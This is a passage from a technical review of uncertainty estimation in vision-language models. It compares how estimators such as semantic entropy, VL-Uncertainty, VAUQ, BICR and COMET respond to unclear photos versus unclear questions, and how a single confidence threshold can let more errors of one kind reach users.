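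This mechanism isn't specific to images, though. If someone asks "where is the bat?" about a photo with an animal and a piece of sports equipment, a model could settle on the animal in all ten runs, and semantic entropy would miss the ambiguity in the question. To explain a modality bias this way, researchers would have to show that models settle on one interpretation too early more often with ambiguous images than with equally ambiguous questions. Huy and colleagues tested this only for images.

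### Rewording against slight noise

Some estimators vary both the question and the image and measure how much the answers change. Huy and colleagues argue that these scores mostly reflect the question's wording. For each VILP image, they made L rewordings of the question and M noisy copies of the image, then generated an answer for each of the L × M combinations. They grouped answers with the same meaning and checked whether each group came mainly from one wording or from one copy of the image.

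For a group c with n(c) answers, of which n(c, l) come from rewording l and n(c, m) from image copy m,

text purity = maxₗ n(c, l) / n(c)

image purity = maxₘ n(c, m) / n(c)

Text purity and image purity are each averaged over all groups of answers, with larger groups given more weight. Suppose there are three rewordings of a question and three copies of its image. If the first wording always produces "pouch", the second "bag" and the third "pocket", each group comes from one wording but is split evenly across the three image copies, so its text purity is 1 and its image purity is 1/3. If the answer depended only on the image copy, the two values would swap.

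| Model | Text purity | Image purity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 54.3% | 38.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 54.1% | 43.4% |
| InternVL3.5 | 47.8% | 40.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 37.4% | 34.6% |

Text purity is higher than image purity for all four models, though the gap is only 1.5 points for Gemma 3 on the adversarial images. The comparison is fair only on a square grid, which has as many rewordings as image copies. If a model always gives the same answer, text purity is 1/L and image purity is 1/M, where L is the number of rewordings and M is the number of image copies, so a grid with fewer rewordings than image copies would automatically favour text.

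The researchers attribute the gap to how much each kind of change shifts the input. They used a separate embedding model to turn each image-question pair into a vector, then measured the cosine distance between the original and eight versions altered by each kind of change. On A-OKVQA, a dataset of questions that need general knowledge, the average distance was 0.056 for rewordings and 0.012 for image noise. On three other datasets, rewordings also shifted the vector at least four times as far as image noise did.

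This makes the purity result much less surprising. The noise had a standard deviation of 20, whereas Wang and colleagues used 100 to 250 in their benchmark. Huy and colleagues deliberately kept the noise slight to stay close to the original image. They tried strengths of up to 500 when testing how well the resulting score detected errors, but they didn't repeat the grid at those strengths. The result therefore shows that ordinary rewordings have a larger effect than slight noise, but not that models are more sensitive to text than to images. Heavy blur or a cutout over the relevant object could reverse the order.

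Rewording the question can dominate an estimator that pools answers across wordings without affecting one that samples repeatedly from a single prompt. If one wording yields "pouch" ten times and another yields "bag" ten times, the entropy is 0 for each wording but 0.69 for the twenty answers combined. A comparison of scores before and after the rewording would therefore find no change. This is consistent with the control experiment by Wang and colleagues, which made such comparisons and found that harmless edits to the question, including paraphrases, barely raised uncertainty scores on most models. An estimator that pools wordings is likely to give high scores to both clear and unclear photos, which makes the unclear ones harder to pick out.

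### Answers that rest on language

A model that ignores the picture can repeat the same guess in every sample. *Grounded or Guessing?* (2026) points out that a confident answer can be correct even when it comes entirely from language habits, as when a model says that a banana in an unreadable photo is yellow.

In *When Language Overwrites Vision*, Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation for invented objects. They found the main directions in which the vectors for ordinary captions vary and removed them from the visual tokens. This made objects in the picture easier to identify from the tokens. In pictures of dining tables without people, cups or bottles, the model also named these missing objects less than half as often on average. This is causal evidence that language patterns contribute to such errors, because the researchers changed the representation directly, but they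 didn't measure whether uncertainty scores improved.

Other evidence suggests that confident answers usually depend on the image. *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (Hoche, Brellmann and Franchi, 2026) analysed models' hidden states and found that high-confidence predictions relied more on visual content than uncertain ones did. This is a correlation across many predictions, so a minority of confident answers could still be guesses from language.

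Accompanying text can affect a model's answer more than habit does. In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave ten models an image, a question and a passage that was correct, misleading or irrelevant, and warned them that the passage might contain errors. When a model's answer from the image alone differed from its answer from the text alone, they counted how often its answer from both followed the text rather than the image. With misleading text about everyday photos, the rate was 86% for LLaVA-NeXT-7B, 29% for Qwen2-VL-7B and 10% for Claude Sonnet. LLaVA's accuracy fell from 79% without the passage to 29% with it.

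These are older models, and they vary too widely to support the claim that vision-language models generally favor text. Placing the passage before the image also increased the preference for text in Phi-3.5, the only model on which Deng and colleagues tested the order. They suggest that the preference comes from training on far more pure text than paired images and text. They support this with a mathematical bound on the expected error for each kind of data, which permits such a preference but doesn't establish it. Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples raised LLaVA's accuracy with misleading text to 71%, so training data can at least change the preference.

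Poor image quality can also make a model rely more on text. *Beyond Modality Preference* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen3-VL followed misleading text on 42% of questions when the image was clear and on 85% under the strongest blur. Yet its accuracy from the blurred images alone was still 65%, compared with 85% with clear images, so the model often discarded visual evidence it could have used.

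Pan and colleagues looked for where this choice happens by examining attention heads, the components that control how much each token draws on the others. They recorded each head's output when the model had only the image, then inserted it into a run where the image and text conflicted. They did the same with outputs from text-only runs. A small set of heads shifted the answer towards the image in the first case and towards the text in the second. Adjusting those heads' attention could also move the answer towards either input.

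### From a preference in answers to a bias in scores

The modality-conflict work shows why a preference for text isn't enough to establish a biased estimator. As described earlier, *When Modalities Conflict* found that models follow an input less often as their relative uncertainty about it grows. The researchers could set the difficulty of each input separately. They made pictures of coloured shapes harder by adding distractors or shrinking and partly hiding the target. They made the text harder by replacing "The square is blue" with a statement that it has the colour of a morpho butterfly's wings. With H_t as the entropy of the model's answer from text alone and H_v as the entropy from the image alone,

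relative uncertainty = 2(H_t − H_v) / (H_t + H_v)

If H_t is 0.3 and H_v is 0.9, the result is −1, so the text is much clearer to the model than the image. The Qwen models tended to prefer the image even when the text was somewhat clearer, whereas the LLaVA models were neutral or leaned towards text. *Beyond Fixed Biases*, the later version of the work, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reports that the link between uncertainty and preference also holds with other measures of uncertainty.

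LLaVA-1.6-7B belongs to the family that is neutral or leans towards text, but its answer entropy from images alone rose from about 0.25 at the lowest difficulty to over 1.5 at the highest. So a model without a strong bias towards images can still produce a score that responds clearly to visual difficulty.

Conflicting text could change this. Suppose a passage supports "grey" and a photo supports "blue", and the model chooses only between those two answers. Take one model whose log-odds favour the text's answer by 3 and another whose log-odds favour the image's answer by 3. Let blurring the photo shift the log-odds by 2 towards the text, and let garbling the passage shift them by 2 towards the image. If the evidence adds up as in the formula of Barua and colleagues, the entropies are:

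| Model | Both clear | Photo blurred | Passage garbled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leans towards text | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.58 |
| Leans towards image | 0.19 | 0.58 | 0.04 |

For the model that leans towards text, blurring the photo lowers the score because it removes the main reason to doubt the passage. The model's preference for text therefore biases the score, and the bias reverses for the other model. But this explanation requires two inputs that support conflicting answers, so it doesn't account for the text lead on VizWiz, where the only text is a question that usually supports no particular answer.

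An uncertainty score may also miss signs of conflict inside the model. *When Modalities Conflict* used the logit lens to track the leading answer across layers. When neither input was clearly preferred, LLaVA-1.6-7B switched between the two candidate answers 1.43 times on average, compared with 0.71 times in easier cases. Switches were rare when the text described a different object, so that the inputs did not really contradict each other. A model that switches in its middle layers may still end with a high probability for one answer, and an estimator that uses only the output would miss the earlier switching.

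### Reasoning that makes the answer predictable

The model's own text can also hide uncertainty. If its reasoning ends with "so the label says tomato soup", the model then gives the answer "tomato soup" a very high probability, however blurred the label was. In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) found that written reasoning usually made token-probability scores worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones, even when it improved accuracy.

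To test the cause, they took 3,900 questions on which Qwen3-VL-8B had mentioned its final answer while reasoning, masked each mention, and recalculated the probability of the same answer. As a control, they masked an equal number of random tokens. They measured ranking by the prediction rejection ratio, where 0 is random and 1 is perfect.

| Condition | Ranking by sequence probability |
|---|---|
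| No reasoning | 0.498 |
| Reasoning | 0.141 |
| Reasoning, answer masked | 0.475 |
| Reasoning, random tokens masked | 0.210 |

Masking the answer restored nearly all of the lost ranking quality. Of the interventions used to test the proposed mechanisms, this one best isolates the effect of the score, because the answer and its accuracy stay the same. The evidence is less clear for mathematics problems, where masking random tokens made the ranking substantially worse.

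Measuring agreement between separately sampled answers mostly avoids the problem, since each run can reach a different conclusion through its own reasoning. With reasoning, the ranking score for agreement rose from 0.345 to 0.684 on visual mathematics but fell from 0.525 to 0.264 on photos of pet breeds. Welch and colleagues focus mainly on lost visual uncertainty. Reasoning could hide doubts about an unclear question in the same way, but they did not compare the two effects.

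### Averaging out accidents of the prompt

A score from a single prompt also reflects arbitrary choices, such as the wording of the question or the size of the image. Liu, Wang and He (2025), in *The Role of Model Confidence on Bias Effects in Measured Uncertainties*, tested how much error detection improves when the effects of these choices are averaged out. They showed GPT-4o 1,000 images from each of two datasets, VL-Checklist and CREPE. Each image came with four descriptions, two true and two false, and the model had to pick a true one.

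For each kind of change, the researchers made ten versions of every prompt, averaged the model's probabilities across them and calculated the entropy of the average. They changed the text by rewording the prompt, reordering the options or changing the option labels, and they changed the image by resizing it, rotating it or adding noise. The table shows the gain in AUROC, in percentage points, over the entropy from a single prompt.

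| Changes combined | VL-Checklist | CREPE |
|---|---|---|
| Three text changes | +6.39 | +7.18 |
| Three image changes | +2.07 | +4.17 |

Part of the gain comes from asking the model more than once. Repeating the unchanged prompt ten times gained 2.1 points on CREPE, about half of the gain from the image changes, but lost 0.8 on VL-Checklist. Two of the three text changes also alter the order and labels of answer options, so they don't apply to open questions. Still, rewording alone gained 2.9 and 5.7 points, more than any single image change.

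Liu and colleagues suggest that the image changes helped less than the text changes because developers already train models on altered images, which makes the models much less sensitive to size, rotation and noise. Combining text and image changes brought no further gain, which they take to mean that the text corrections already capture most of the relevant bias. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment tests only the effect of the corrections. Rewording and rotation can't be measured on a common scale, so the same pattern could have appeared because the image changes were weaker.

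They also report that using a single prompt makes GPT-4o more overconfident when its confidence, averaged across prompts, is low. Some of this effect follows from how averaging changes entropy. If one prompt gives two options probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives 0.1 and 0.9, each has an entropy of 0.33, but their average has an entropy of 0.69. Items on which prompts disagree will therefore tend to have both low averaged confidence and a large apparent drop in entropy under a single prompt.

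The larger gain from text changes means accidental features of the prompt disturbed GPT-4o's scores more than those of the image did. This is a different problem from responding too little to an unclear image. Researchers could test the training explanation by training otherwise identical models with and without altered images and comparing how much each gains from the image corrections.

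## Do estimators designed for images and text remove the imbalance?

Estimators designed for images and text don't reliably remove the imbalance. Some detect unclear photos and unclear questions better than a general-purpose score does, but they tend to improve on both, so the gap stays about the same. Others respond strongly to image damage but barely to the question. Wang and colleagues tested a probe trained with black images on three models. It detected both sources of uncertainty about equally well on two of them and was close to chance on the third.

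The papers that introduced these methods mostly measured how well a score separates wrong answers from right ones. Wang and colleagues measured how well it separates unclear inputs from clean ones, so a poor result in their test doesn't refute a good result in the original paper.

### Blurring the photo and rewording the question

Zhang, Zhang and Zheng (2024) reasoned in *VL-Uncertainty* that a confident model should give the same answer to slightly different versions of the same question. Their method blurs the photo at five increasing radii, from 0.6 to 1.4, all far milder than the blur in Wang and colleagues' benchmark. A small language model rewords the question five times at increasing temperature. The method pairs the blurred photos with the reworded questions in order, from mildest to strongest, samples one answer from each pair, groups the answers by meaning and takes the entropy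 of the groups. It needs only the answers, so it also works on closed models.

Zhang and colleagues flagged an answer as wrong if its entropy exceeded 1 and counted how often the flag was right. Their method beat semantic entropy for all ten models on all four datasets. With LLaVA-1.5-7B on MM-Vet, a set of 218 open questions, their method was right 82.1% of the time, compared with 72.5% for semantic entropy. With only blurring it was right 77.1% of the time, and with only rewording 74.3%. Blurring therefore helped more than rewording here, even though rewording usually changes the answers more than slight image noise does.

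Accuracy at a fixed threshold is a weak test, though. Changing the input tends to make the answers more varied, so more of them cross the uncertainty threshold. If a model is usually wrong, flagging more answers raises the accuracy even when the score ranks them no better. The advantage mostly disappears under AUROC, which avoids this problem. VL-Uncertainty beat semantic entropy in 10 of 16 comparisons in *VAUQ* (Park, Oh and colleagues, 2026) and in 3 of 11 by Huy and colleagues. Both teams were promoting a rival method, but they had no obvious reason to favour semantic entropy.

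The method is also sensitive to the choice of rewording model. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the 3-billion-parameter model with a 7-billion-parameter one from the same family, accuracy on MM-Vet fell from 82.1% to 73.4%. They suggest that larger models add unnecessary details to the question.

### Changing only the photo

Visual Semantic Entropy, from Huy and colleagues, leaves the question alone. It adds slight random noise to the photo ten times, samples one answer from each copy at a temperature of 1 and groups the answers by meaning. It then picks the most typical answer in each group and measures how far apart these typical answers are:

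Visual Semantic Entropy = Σ wₖ wⱼ d(pₖ, pⱼ), over all pairs of different groups

Here wₖ is the share of answers in group k, pₖ is the group's typical answer, and d is the distance in meaning between two answers. Suppose six answers say "pouch", three say "bag" and one says "pocket". If every distance is 1, the score is 0.54. If the classifier rates the three words as fairly close, so that every distance is 0.5, the score is 0.27. Ordinary semantic entropy would be 0.90 in both cases because it doesn't measure how different the meanings are.

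On A-OKVQA, the method reached an AUROC of 0.783 with Qwen2.5-VL, compared with 0.702 for semantic entropy and 0.756 for VL-Uncertainty. Most of the gain over semantic entropy came from adding noise, which by itself raised semantic entropy's AUROC to 0.761. The new formula without noise reached 0.711.

Huy and colleagues also restricted the noise to certain parts of the picture. Noise on the objects named in the question or answer gave 0.791, and noise everywhere else gave 0.752. Adding noise to the relevant objects helps more, but some of the benefit seems to come from adding noise anywhere in the picture.

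The score can still reflect an unclear question, because a garbled question can produce varied answers at a temperature of 1. It probably leans more towards the image than plain sampling does, but Huy and colleagues didn't compare unclear questions with clear ones, and Wang and colleagues didn't test the method.

### Hiding the part of the photo that matters

VAUQ tests whether an answer depends on the picture by hiding the most important parts of it. The model first answers normally. The method then adds up how much attention the answer's tokens paid to each image patch in the middle and later layers, and hides the patches with the highest totals. Finally, it recalculates the mean token entropy of the same answer without those patches:

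VAUQ = H − α(H_mask − H)

VAUQ's score is H − α(H_mask − H), where H is the entropy with the whole picture, H_mask is the entropy with the important patches hidden, and α sets how much the difference counts. If H is 0.3, H_mask is 1.5 and α is 0.8, the score is 0.3 − 0.96 = −0.66, because the model became much less sure without the evidence. If H_mask is 0.35 instead, the score is 0.26. The model was equally confident with the whole picture in both cases, but in the second it hardly needed the picture, so VAUQ rates the answer as more uncertain.

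Park and colleagues found that VAUQ had the highest AUROC in 14 of 16 combinations of model and dataset. The largest gain was on VILP, where the wording suggests one answer and the picture may show another. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, VAUQ scored 0.770 on VILP, while semantic entropy scored 0.637. VAUQ also took 0.73 seconds per question, compared with 7.05 for semantic entropy, because it doesn't generate extra answers.

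Each part of the formula works better on a different kind of image. On VILP images that match common knowledge, entropy alone had an AUROC of 0.83 and the image term 0.61. On images that contradict it, entropy fell to 0.48 and the image term rose to 0.75. The combined score reached 0.84 and 0.70, so it worked on both kinds but did worse than the image term alone on the contradictory images.

### Giving more weight to words that depend on the photo

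VIG-TUQ, from Hoche and colleagues, starts from the idea that some words in an answer tell more about its reliability than others. For each token, it measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change when the image is removed, and how much attention the token pays to the image. It turns both measures into weights and adds up the weighted token entropies:

VIG-TUQ = Σ (a·Jₜ + b·Aₜ) Hₜ

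Jₜ is the token's share of the total change in probabilities, Aₜ is its share of the total attention, and Hₜ is its entropy. For example, suppose the tokens in the answer "a red cup" have entropies of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2, which average 0.4. If "red" depends most on the photo and the combined weights are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, the score is 0.68.

Averaged over seven models, VIG-TUQ had an AUROC of 0.679 for separating wrong from right answers on VizWiz, compared with 0.650 for plain token entropy and 0.649 for semantic entropy. Hoche and colleagues tuned the settings for each model and dataset. With one setting per model, the average gain across four datasets fell from 0.031 to 0.020 on Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

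VIG-TUQ's weights always add up to the same total, so they only redistribute importance among an answer's own words and don't penalize an answer that completely ignores the image. The token in a one-token answer always gets the same weight, so VIG-TUQ ranks such answers exactly as token entropy does. In longer answers, VIG-TUQ could also lean towards the image, because it discounts uncertainty in words that don't depend on the image. Wang and colleagues didn't include VIG-TUQ in their tests.

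### Training a probe with black images

*Grounded or Guessing?* introduces BICR, which trains a small neural network, called a probe, to output a confidence using the model's hidden state just before the answer begins. During training, the probe also receives the hidden state for the same question with a black image. If the model's answer to the real photo was correct, a ranking term in the training objective pushes the confidence for the photo above that for the black image. This term would penalize a probe that gives 0.80 to the photo and 0.79 to the black image, because the probe is apparently relying on the question alone.

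After training, the probe needs only the real photo, so it adds almost no computation. In the original tests on five models, BICR was the best calibrated of eight methods and the best at separating right answers from wrong ones. It used between an eighteenth and a quarter as many parameters as the strongest competing probe.

### Results on unclear photos and questions

Wang and colleagues tested VL-Uncertainty, VAUQ and BICR on the human-labelled VizWiz items. They compared each method with a simpler version of itself to see what the image-specific part adds. Each cell gives the AUROC for unclear images, unclear questions and cross-modal items, in that order.

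| Method | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Gemma 4 12B | LLaVA-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| VL-Uncertainty | 0.61 / 0.64 / 0.63 | 0.48 / 0.59 / 0.64 | 0.57 / 0.55 / 0.58 |
| Semantic entropy, same sampling | 0.65 / 0.67 / 0.63 | 0.50 / 0.63 / 0.70 | 0.60 / 0.58 / 0.59 |
| VAUQ | 0.80 / 0.82 / 0.76 | 0.87 / 0.89 / 0.78 | 0.77 / 0.71 / 0.71 |
| Entropy, nothing hidden | 0.78 / 0.81 / 0.74 | 0.79 / 0.80 / 0.80 | 0.75 / 0.70 / 0.67 |
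| VAUQ, random patches hidden | 0.75 / 0.78 / 0.74 | 0.85 / 0.88 / 0.78 | 0.75 / 0.70 / 0.67 |
| BICR | 0.90 / 0.89 / 0.54 | 0.87 / 0.87 / 0.80 | 0.53 / 0.46 / 0.55 |
| BICR, no ranking term | 0.86 / 0.87 / 0.51 | 0.83 / 0.85 / 0.80 | 0.54 / 0.45 / 0.56 |

VL-Uncertainty did worse than matched semantic entropy in 14 of 15 combinations of model and source, counting two Gemini models that the table leaves out. The exception was unclear images on Gemini 3.1 Pro, where it led by 0.01. Longer answers helped VL-Uncertainty slightly on LLaVA, but not on Qwen. The gap between questions and images was similar with both methods. On Gemini 3.8 Flash it stayed at 0.11, and on Gemini 3.1 Pro it fell from 0.14 with semantic entropy to 0.10 with VL-Uncertainty.

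One possible reason is that rewording a garbled question removes the problem it is supposed to reveal. A language model asked to reword "what the of is Tuesday this?" without changing its meaning may well produce a sensible question. Slightly blurring a photo that is already unreadable also changes it little. Wang and colleagues didn't check the reworded questions, so this explanation is a guess.

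On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, VAUQ beat the random mask for all three sources, by 0.05 for images, 0.04 for questions and 0.02 for cross-modal items, so attention does pick out patches that matter. But hiding random patches made the score worse than hiding nothing, and VAUQ's gain over plain entropy was only about 0.02 for each source. On Gemma, VAUQ improved on plain entropy by 0.08 for images and 0.09 for questions, but a random mask gave most of that improvement.

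VAUQ narrowed the gap only slightly on Qwen, where the lead for questions fell from 0.025 with plain entropy to 0.021, and widened it on LLaVA, where the lead for images grew from 0.048 to 0.061. The image term seems to respond to problems in either input. Used alone on Qwen, with a smaller effect of masking counted as more uncertainty, it would separate unclear images from clean items with an AUROC of 0.709 and unclear questions from clean items with an AUROC of 0.706. This makes sense, because an unclear question gives the model no basis for relying on any particular part of the photo.

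BICR has the strongest results for images and questions on Qwen, and its training objective may have helped close the gap between them. A probe trained only to predict whether answers are correct scored 0.77 for images and 0.83 for questions. Adding a penalty for the squared error of its confidence raised the scores to 0.86 and 0.87, and adding the ranking term raised them to 0.90 and 0.89. Training settings were selected separately for each version, so these increases don't exactly isolate the effect of each term.

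The results on other sources and models are much less encouraging. For cross-modal items, BICR barely beat chance on Qwen but reached 0.80 on Gemma. On LLaVA it failed for all three sources. The training data may partly explain this. Wang and colleagues trained the probes on 430 computer-generated CLEVR questions and applied them to photos taken by blind people, whereas the original work covered general, medical and financial images. Their result shows that a probe can transfer very well or not at all, but it isn't a test of the published probe. Anyone using a probe would have to check it on their own model and photos.

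### Scores with a lean built in

Wang and colleagues also tested two scores that directly measure how the model processes the image. Both can respond unequally to images and questions because of how they work.

Response SVAR adds up the attention from the answer to the image and reverses the sign, so less attention gives a higher uncertainty score. The other score comes from Dropout Decoding, a method for generating more reliable answers. Its "aleatoric" part is calculated the same way as Huy and colleagues' visual entropy. Wang and colleagues tested only this score and its companion, without the full method's changes to answer generation.

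The next table gives the median URR, the share of items whose score rises, for image edits first and question edits second.

| Score | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | LLaVA-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy | 0.79 / 0.63 | 0.65 / 0.78 |
| VAUQ | 0.71 / 0.54 | 0.59 / 0.70 |
| BICR | 0.83 / 0.65 | 0.71 / 0.47 |
| Response SVAR | 0.84 / 0.49 | 0.75 / 0.28 |
| Dropout Decoding, aleatoric part | 1.00 / 0.42 | 0.64 / 0.42 |
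| VL-Uncertainty | 0.39 / 0.32 | 0.20 / 0.20 |

The image edits caused more errors than the question edits on Qwen, so even an unbiased score should rise more often for image edits. But all the scores were tested on the same edits, and the gap on Qwen is 0.16 for token entropy, 0.36 for Response SVAR and 0.58 for the Dropout Decoding score. On LLaVA, token entropy rises more often for question edits, while the other two still rise more often for image edits. The severity of the edits can't explain these differences between scores, so at least some of the imbalance must come from the scores themselves.

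The definition of the Dropout Decoding score suggests why. In most prompts the question comes after the image, so the visual tokens can't use it, and changing the question can't change the score apart from tiny rounding differences. Damaging the image changes every visual token. On Qwen, the score rose for every item under the typical image edit.

The Dropout Decoding score reliably rises when an image is edited, but the rise doesn't indicate whether the edit affects the answer. Across the image edits on Qwen, the correlation between the rise in this score and a correct answer turning wrong was only 0.02, compared with 0.15 for token entropy.

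Response SVAR is harder to explain because the question can affect it. Each token has a fixed amount of attention to divide among the tokens before it. If a damaged picture offers little useful information, more attention may go to the text, which raises the score. Damaging the question could have the opposite effect, since text that makes less sense or has fewer words may leave more attention for the picture. The score would then fall even though the question had become less clear. LLaVA's URR of 0.28 for question edits is consistent with this explanation, but Wang and colleagues didn't test it.

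An estimator that favors one modality under artificial edits may not favor it with real photos. On the VizWiz items, Response SVAR detected unclear images and unclear questions about equally well on Qwen, at 0.83 and 0.82. On LLaVA, it did better on questions (0.72) than on images (0.61), whereas under edits it did better on images. The two VizWiz groups contain different photos and questions, so their answers differ in many ways that can affect attention.

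On Qwen, the Dropout Decoding score separated VizWiz items with unclear questions from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.70, even though it probably doesn't depend on the question. If so, the photos in the two groups must differ in some way that affects the score. This is another reason to doubt that the text subset contains only problems with the text, and it could help explain why other estimators do well there. On LLaVA the score's AUROC was 0.47, so the difference isn't detectable in every model's visual tokens.

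### What ties do to the comparison

VL-Uncertainty's score has only seven possible values, because five answers can split into groups in seven ways, from all the same to all different. Many items will therefore have the same score before and after an edit. These ties lower the URR, so the method's low URRs don't mean that its scores usually fall after an edit.

Ties lower the URR. If 60 of 100 scores tie, 30 rise and 10 fall, the URR is 0.30, even though three quarters of the scores that changed went up. Comparing VL-Uncertainty's URR of 0.39 with VAUQ's 0.71 is therefore unfair, because VAUQ's scores can take almost any value and so rarely tie.

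Ties also complicate the comparison between images and questions. An edit that makes a model refuse every time produces identical answers, which may create more ties than an edit that makes it guess. Wang and colleagues didn't record the share of ties in these runs, so nobody can correct the figures for ties using the published results.

The Dropout Decoding score's 0.42 for question edits is roughly what we would expect if the edits had no effect. If rounding moves the score up as often as down, ties on about 17% of items would produce this figure. The 0.28 for Response SVAR on LLaVA would need ties on about 45% of items. That many ties seems unlikely for an average of many attention weights, so Response SVAR probably falls for most garbled questions.

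### Separate scores for each source

If an application's only uncertainty score responds only to the image, the application will miss garbled questions. The same score could be useful alongside a second one that responds only to the question, because the user would then know whether to retake the photo or rephrase the question.

Chun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *COMET*, come closest to this. Their method divides uncertainty into one term that depends on the question alone and another that depends on the image given the question:

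uncertainty = log K + (2 log Z₁ − log Z₂)

K is the number of answers that would fit the question without the picture. For each one, the model estimates the probability that it is valid for this picture. Z₁ is the average of those probabilities, and Z₂ is the average of their squares.

For the question "What colour is the cup?" with ten possible colours, the first term is log 10, or 2.30. If the photo clearly shows one red cup, Z₁ and Z₂ are both 0.1, the second term is −2.30, and the total is 0. If there is also a blue cup, two colours fit and the total is 0.69. If the photo is so dark that every colour has a probability of 0.5, the second term is 0 and the total is 2.30.

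Chun and colleagues trained a small module to predict the terms directly from the image and question, so nobody has to list candidate answers for each new question. To build the training data, they collected possible answers from existing datasets and had a vision-language model judge them. With Qwen3-VL-2B, the module separated wrong from right answers with an average AUROC of 0.785 on three open-question datasets. The best competing method, which asks the model whether its own answer is correct, reached 0.685. The module depends heavily on a final round of training on labelled questions similar to those in the tests. Without that round, its average AUROC over a wider set of eight tests fell from 0.798 to 0.592.

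Chun and colleagues changed one input at a time and found that the terms behaved as intended. Making an image more ambiguous raises the second term without changing the first, and a question that allows more answers has a higher first term. But the two terms don't correspond to how unclear the question and the image are. "What letter is on the bottle?" is a clear question, but its first term is high because it has 26 possible answers. "Is this flower pretty?" has a low first term because it has only two possible answers, even though people may disagree about which is right. The second term rises both for a dark photo and for a photo with two cups, although these problems need different remedies.

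*VL-Calibration* separates visual confidence from reasoning confidence, but this doesn't separate the image from the question either, since a garbled question could disrupt both. Another reason for caution is the earlier evidence that the trained model's confidence hardly changes when its image description does. Wang and colleagues couldn't test the method because they found no released version for either of their two main models.

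None of the scores that Wang and colleagues tested is ready to be used in a pair, with one score for the image and one for the question. The image term in VAUQ responds to unclear questions as much as to unclear photos. The Dropout Decoding score comes closer to responding only to the image, but it doesn't account for which part of the image the question is about. The accompanying "epistemic" score doesn't help with the question, because it measures how much the visual tokens differ from their average. On Qwen, it tends to be lower for unclear images than for clean ones.

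Two separate scores would also miss some cross-modal problems. In the two-cup example, the photo and the question are each clear, so a score based on only one of them has nothing to detect. An application would need a third score based on both. More scores mean more false alarms. If each of two independent scores wrongly flags 5% of clean inputs, together they flag almost 10%.

The benchmark's edited items would test such a pair of scores better than its VizWiz subsets, because the original photos would be the same in both groups. Researchers could take a clean item, damage either the photo or the question, and check whether the two scores show which one was damaged.

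## What happens when people rely on these confidence scores?

When an uncertainty score detects one kind of problem better than another, a single threshold lets through more errors of the kind it detects less well, and the overall error rate does not reveal this difference. There is little direct evidence of this in deployed systems. The closest tests found that scores were only weakly related to new errors, whether the image or the question was edited.

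### One threshold, two kinds of error

In selective answering, an application shows an answer if its uncertainty score is at or below a threshold. Otherwise, it withholds the answer or refers the question to a person. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes the trade-off between coverage and selective risk. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and selective risk is the average loss on those answers, which here is the error rate. A stricter threshold usually lowers both. *SIEVES* (2026) adds that developers need a score, not just a fixed yes or no, because they don't know in advance how much risk a user will accept.

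Suppose an application receives 1,000 questions (all numbers here are invented). Of these, 200 come with a bad photo, 200 are unclear questions about good photos, and 600 have no problem. The model gets half the questions wrong in each of the first two groups and answers all the others correctly. A single confidence threshold flags 40 of the 100 photo errors, 70 of the 100 question errors, and 90 correct answers.

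| Input | Wrong answers flagged | Wrong answers shown | Correct answers shown | Error rate without / with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad photo | 40 | 60 | 80 | 50% / 43% |
| Unclear question | 70 | 30 | 80 | 50% / 27% |
| No problem | 0 | 0 | 550 | 0% / 0% |
| All | 110 | 90 | 710 | 20% / 11% |

Twice as many photo errors as question errors get through, and when the application answers a question about a bad photo, the answer is still wrong 43% of the time. A developer who looks only at the last row might well be satisfied, because it shows the error rate falling by almost half while the application still answers 80% of questions.

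The overall rate also depends on the mix of problems. If 150 of the 200 errors came from photos and 50 from questions, the same threshold would let through 105 errors instead of 90. With the proportions reversed, it would let through 75. A developer who tests with colleagues' well-lit photos could therefore underestimate how many errors will reach blind users.

This can happen even with an unbiased estimator, if the photo errors are simply harder to detect.

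Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found a similar effect in older image and text classifiers. On all five of their datasets, average accuracy improved as the classifiers declined to answer more cases, but the group with the lowest accuracy improved less than the others or became less accurate. On a dataset of sentence pairs, declining half of the cases raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the next-worst group's from 77% to 95%. On a dataset of celebrity photos, the worst group's accuracy fell because the classifier was more confident when it was wrong about that group than when it was right. The groups differed in traits such as gender or image background, not in whether the photo or the question was unclear, so the study supports the general mechanism but not the invented figures.

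### A flag needs the right response

The 200 flagged answers also need different responses. Always asking for a new photo might fix the 40 flagged photo errors, but the 70 people with unclear questions would take another picture needlessly. Asking everyone to rephrase would not fix the photo errors. Referring every flagged case to a person could help both groups, but staff would then have to handle a fifth of all questions, including 90 that the model had answered correctly.

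Sometimes the application has to ask the user for a different view, because neither a sharper photo of the same view nor a new question will help. If the expiry date is on the back of a tin, for example, the user has to turn the tin round.

### Do rising scores track new errors?

An uncertainty score that rises after any damage to the input is less useful than one that rises most when the damage makes the model wrong. Wang and colleagues tested this on 462 CLEVR questions whose answers they had checked against the scene records. They edited the image or the question and recorded, for each item, the change in the score (ΔU, after minus before) and whether a correct answer turned wrong (H, 1 if it did and 0 otherwise). They left out items where the model declined to answer after the edit.

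The Hallucination Consistency Coefficient (HCC) is the correlation between ΔU and H:

HCC = (mean ΔU where H = 1 − mean ΔU where H = 0) / s × √(n₁n₀ / n²)

Here, s is the standard deviation of all the changes, n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of items with and without a new error, and n is their total. Suppose an edit causes new errors in 20 of 100 items. If the score rises by an average of 0.30 for those 20 and 0.10 for the rest, with a standard deviation of 0.40, the HCC is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. If the edit causes only five new errors but the averages and standard deviation stay the same, the HCC falls to 0.11.

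The HCC is lower when errors are rare, so it is a poor way to compare image edits with question edits. For mean token entropy on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the median HCC was 0.15 for image edits and 0.09 for question edits. But the question edits caused fewer errors, which would explain part of the difference.

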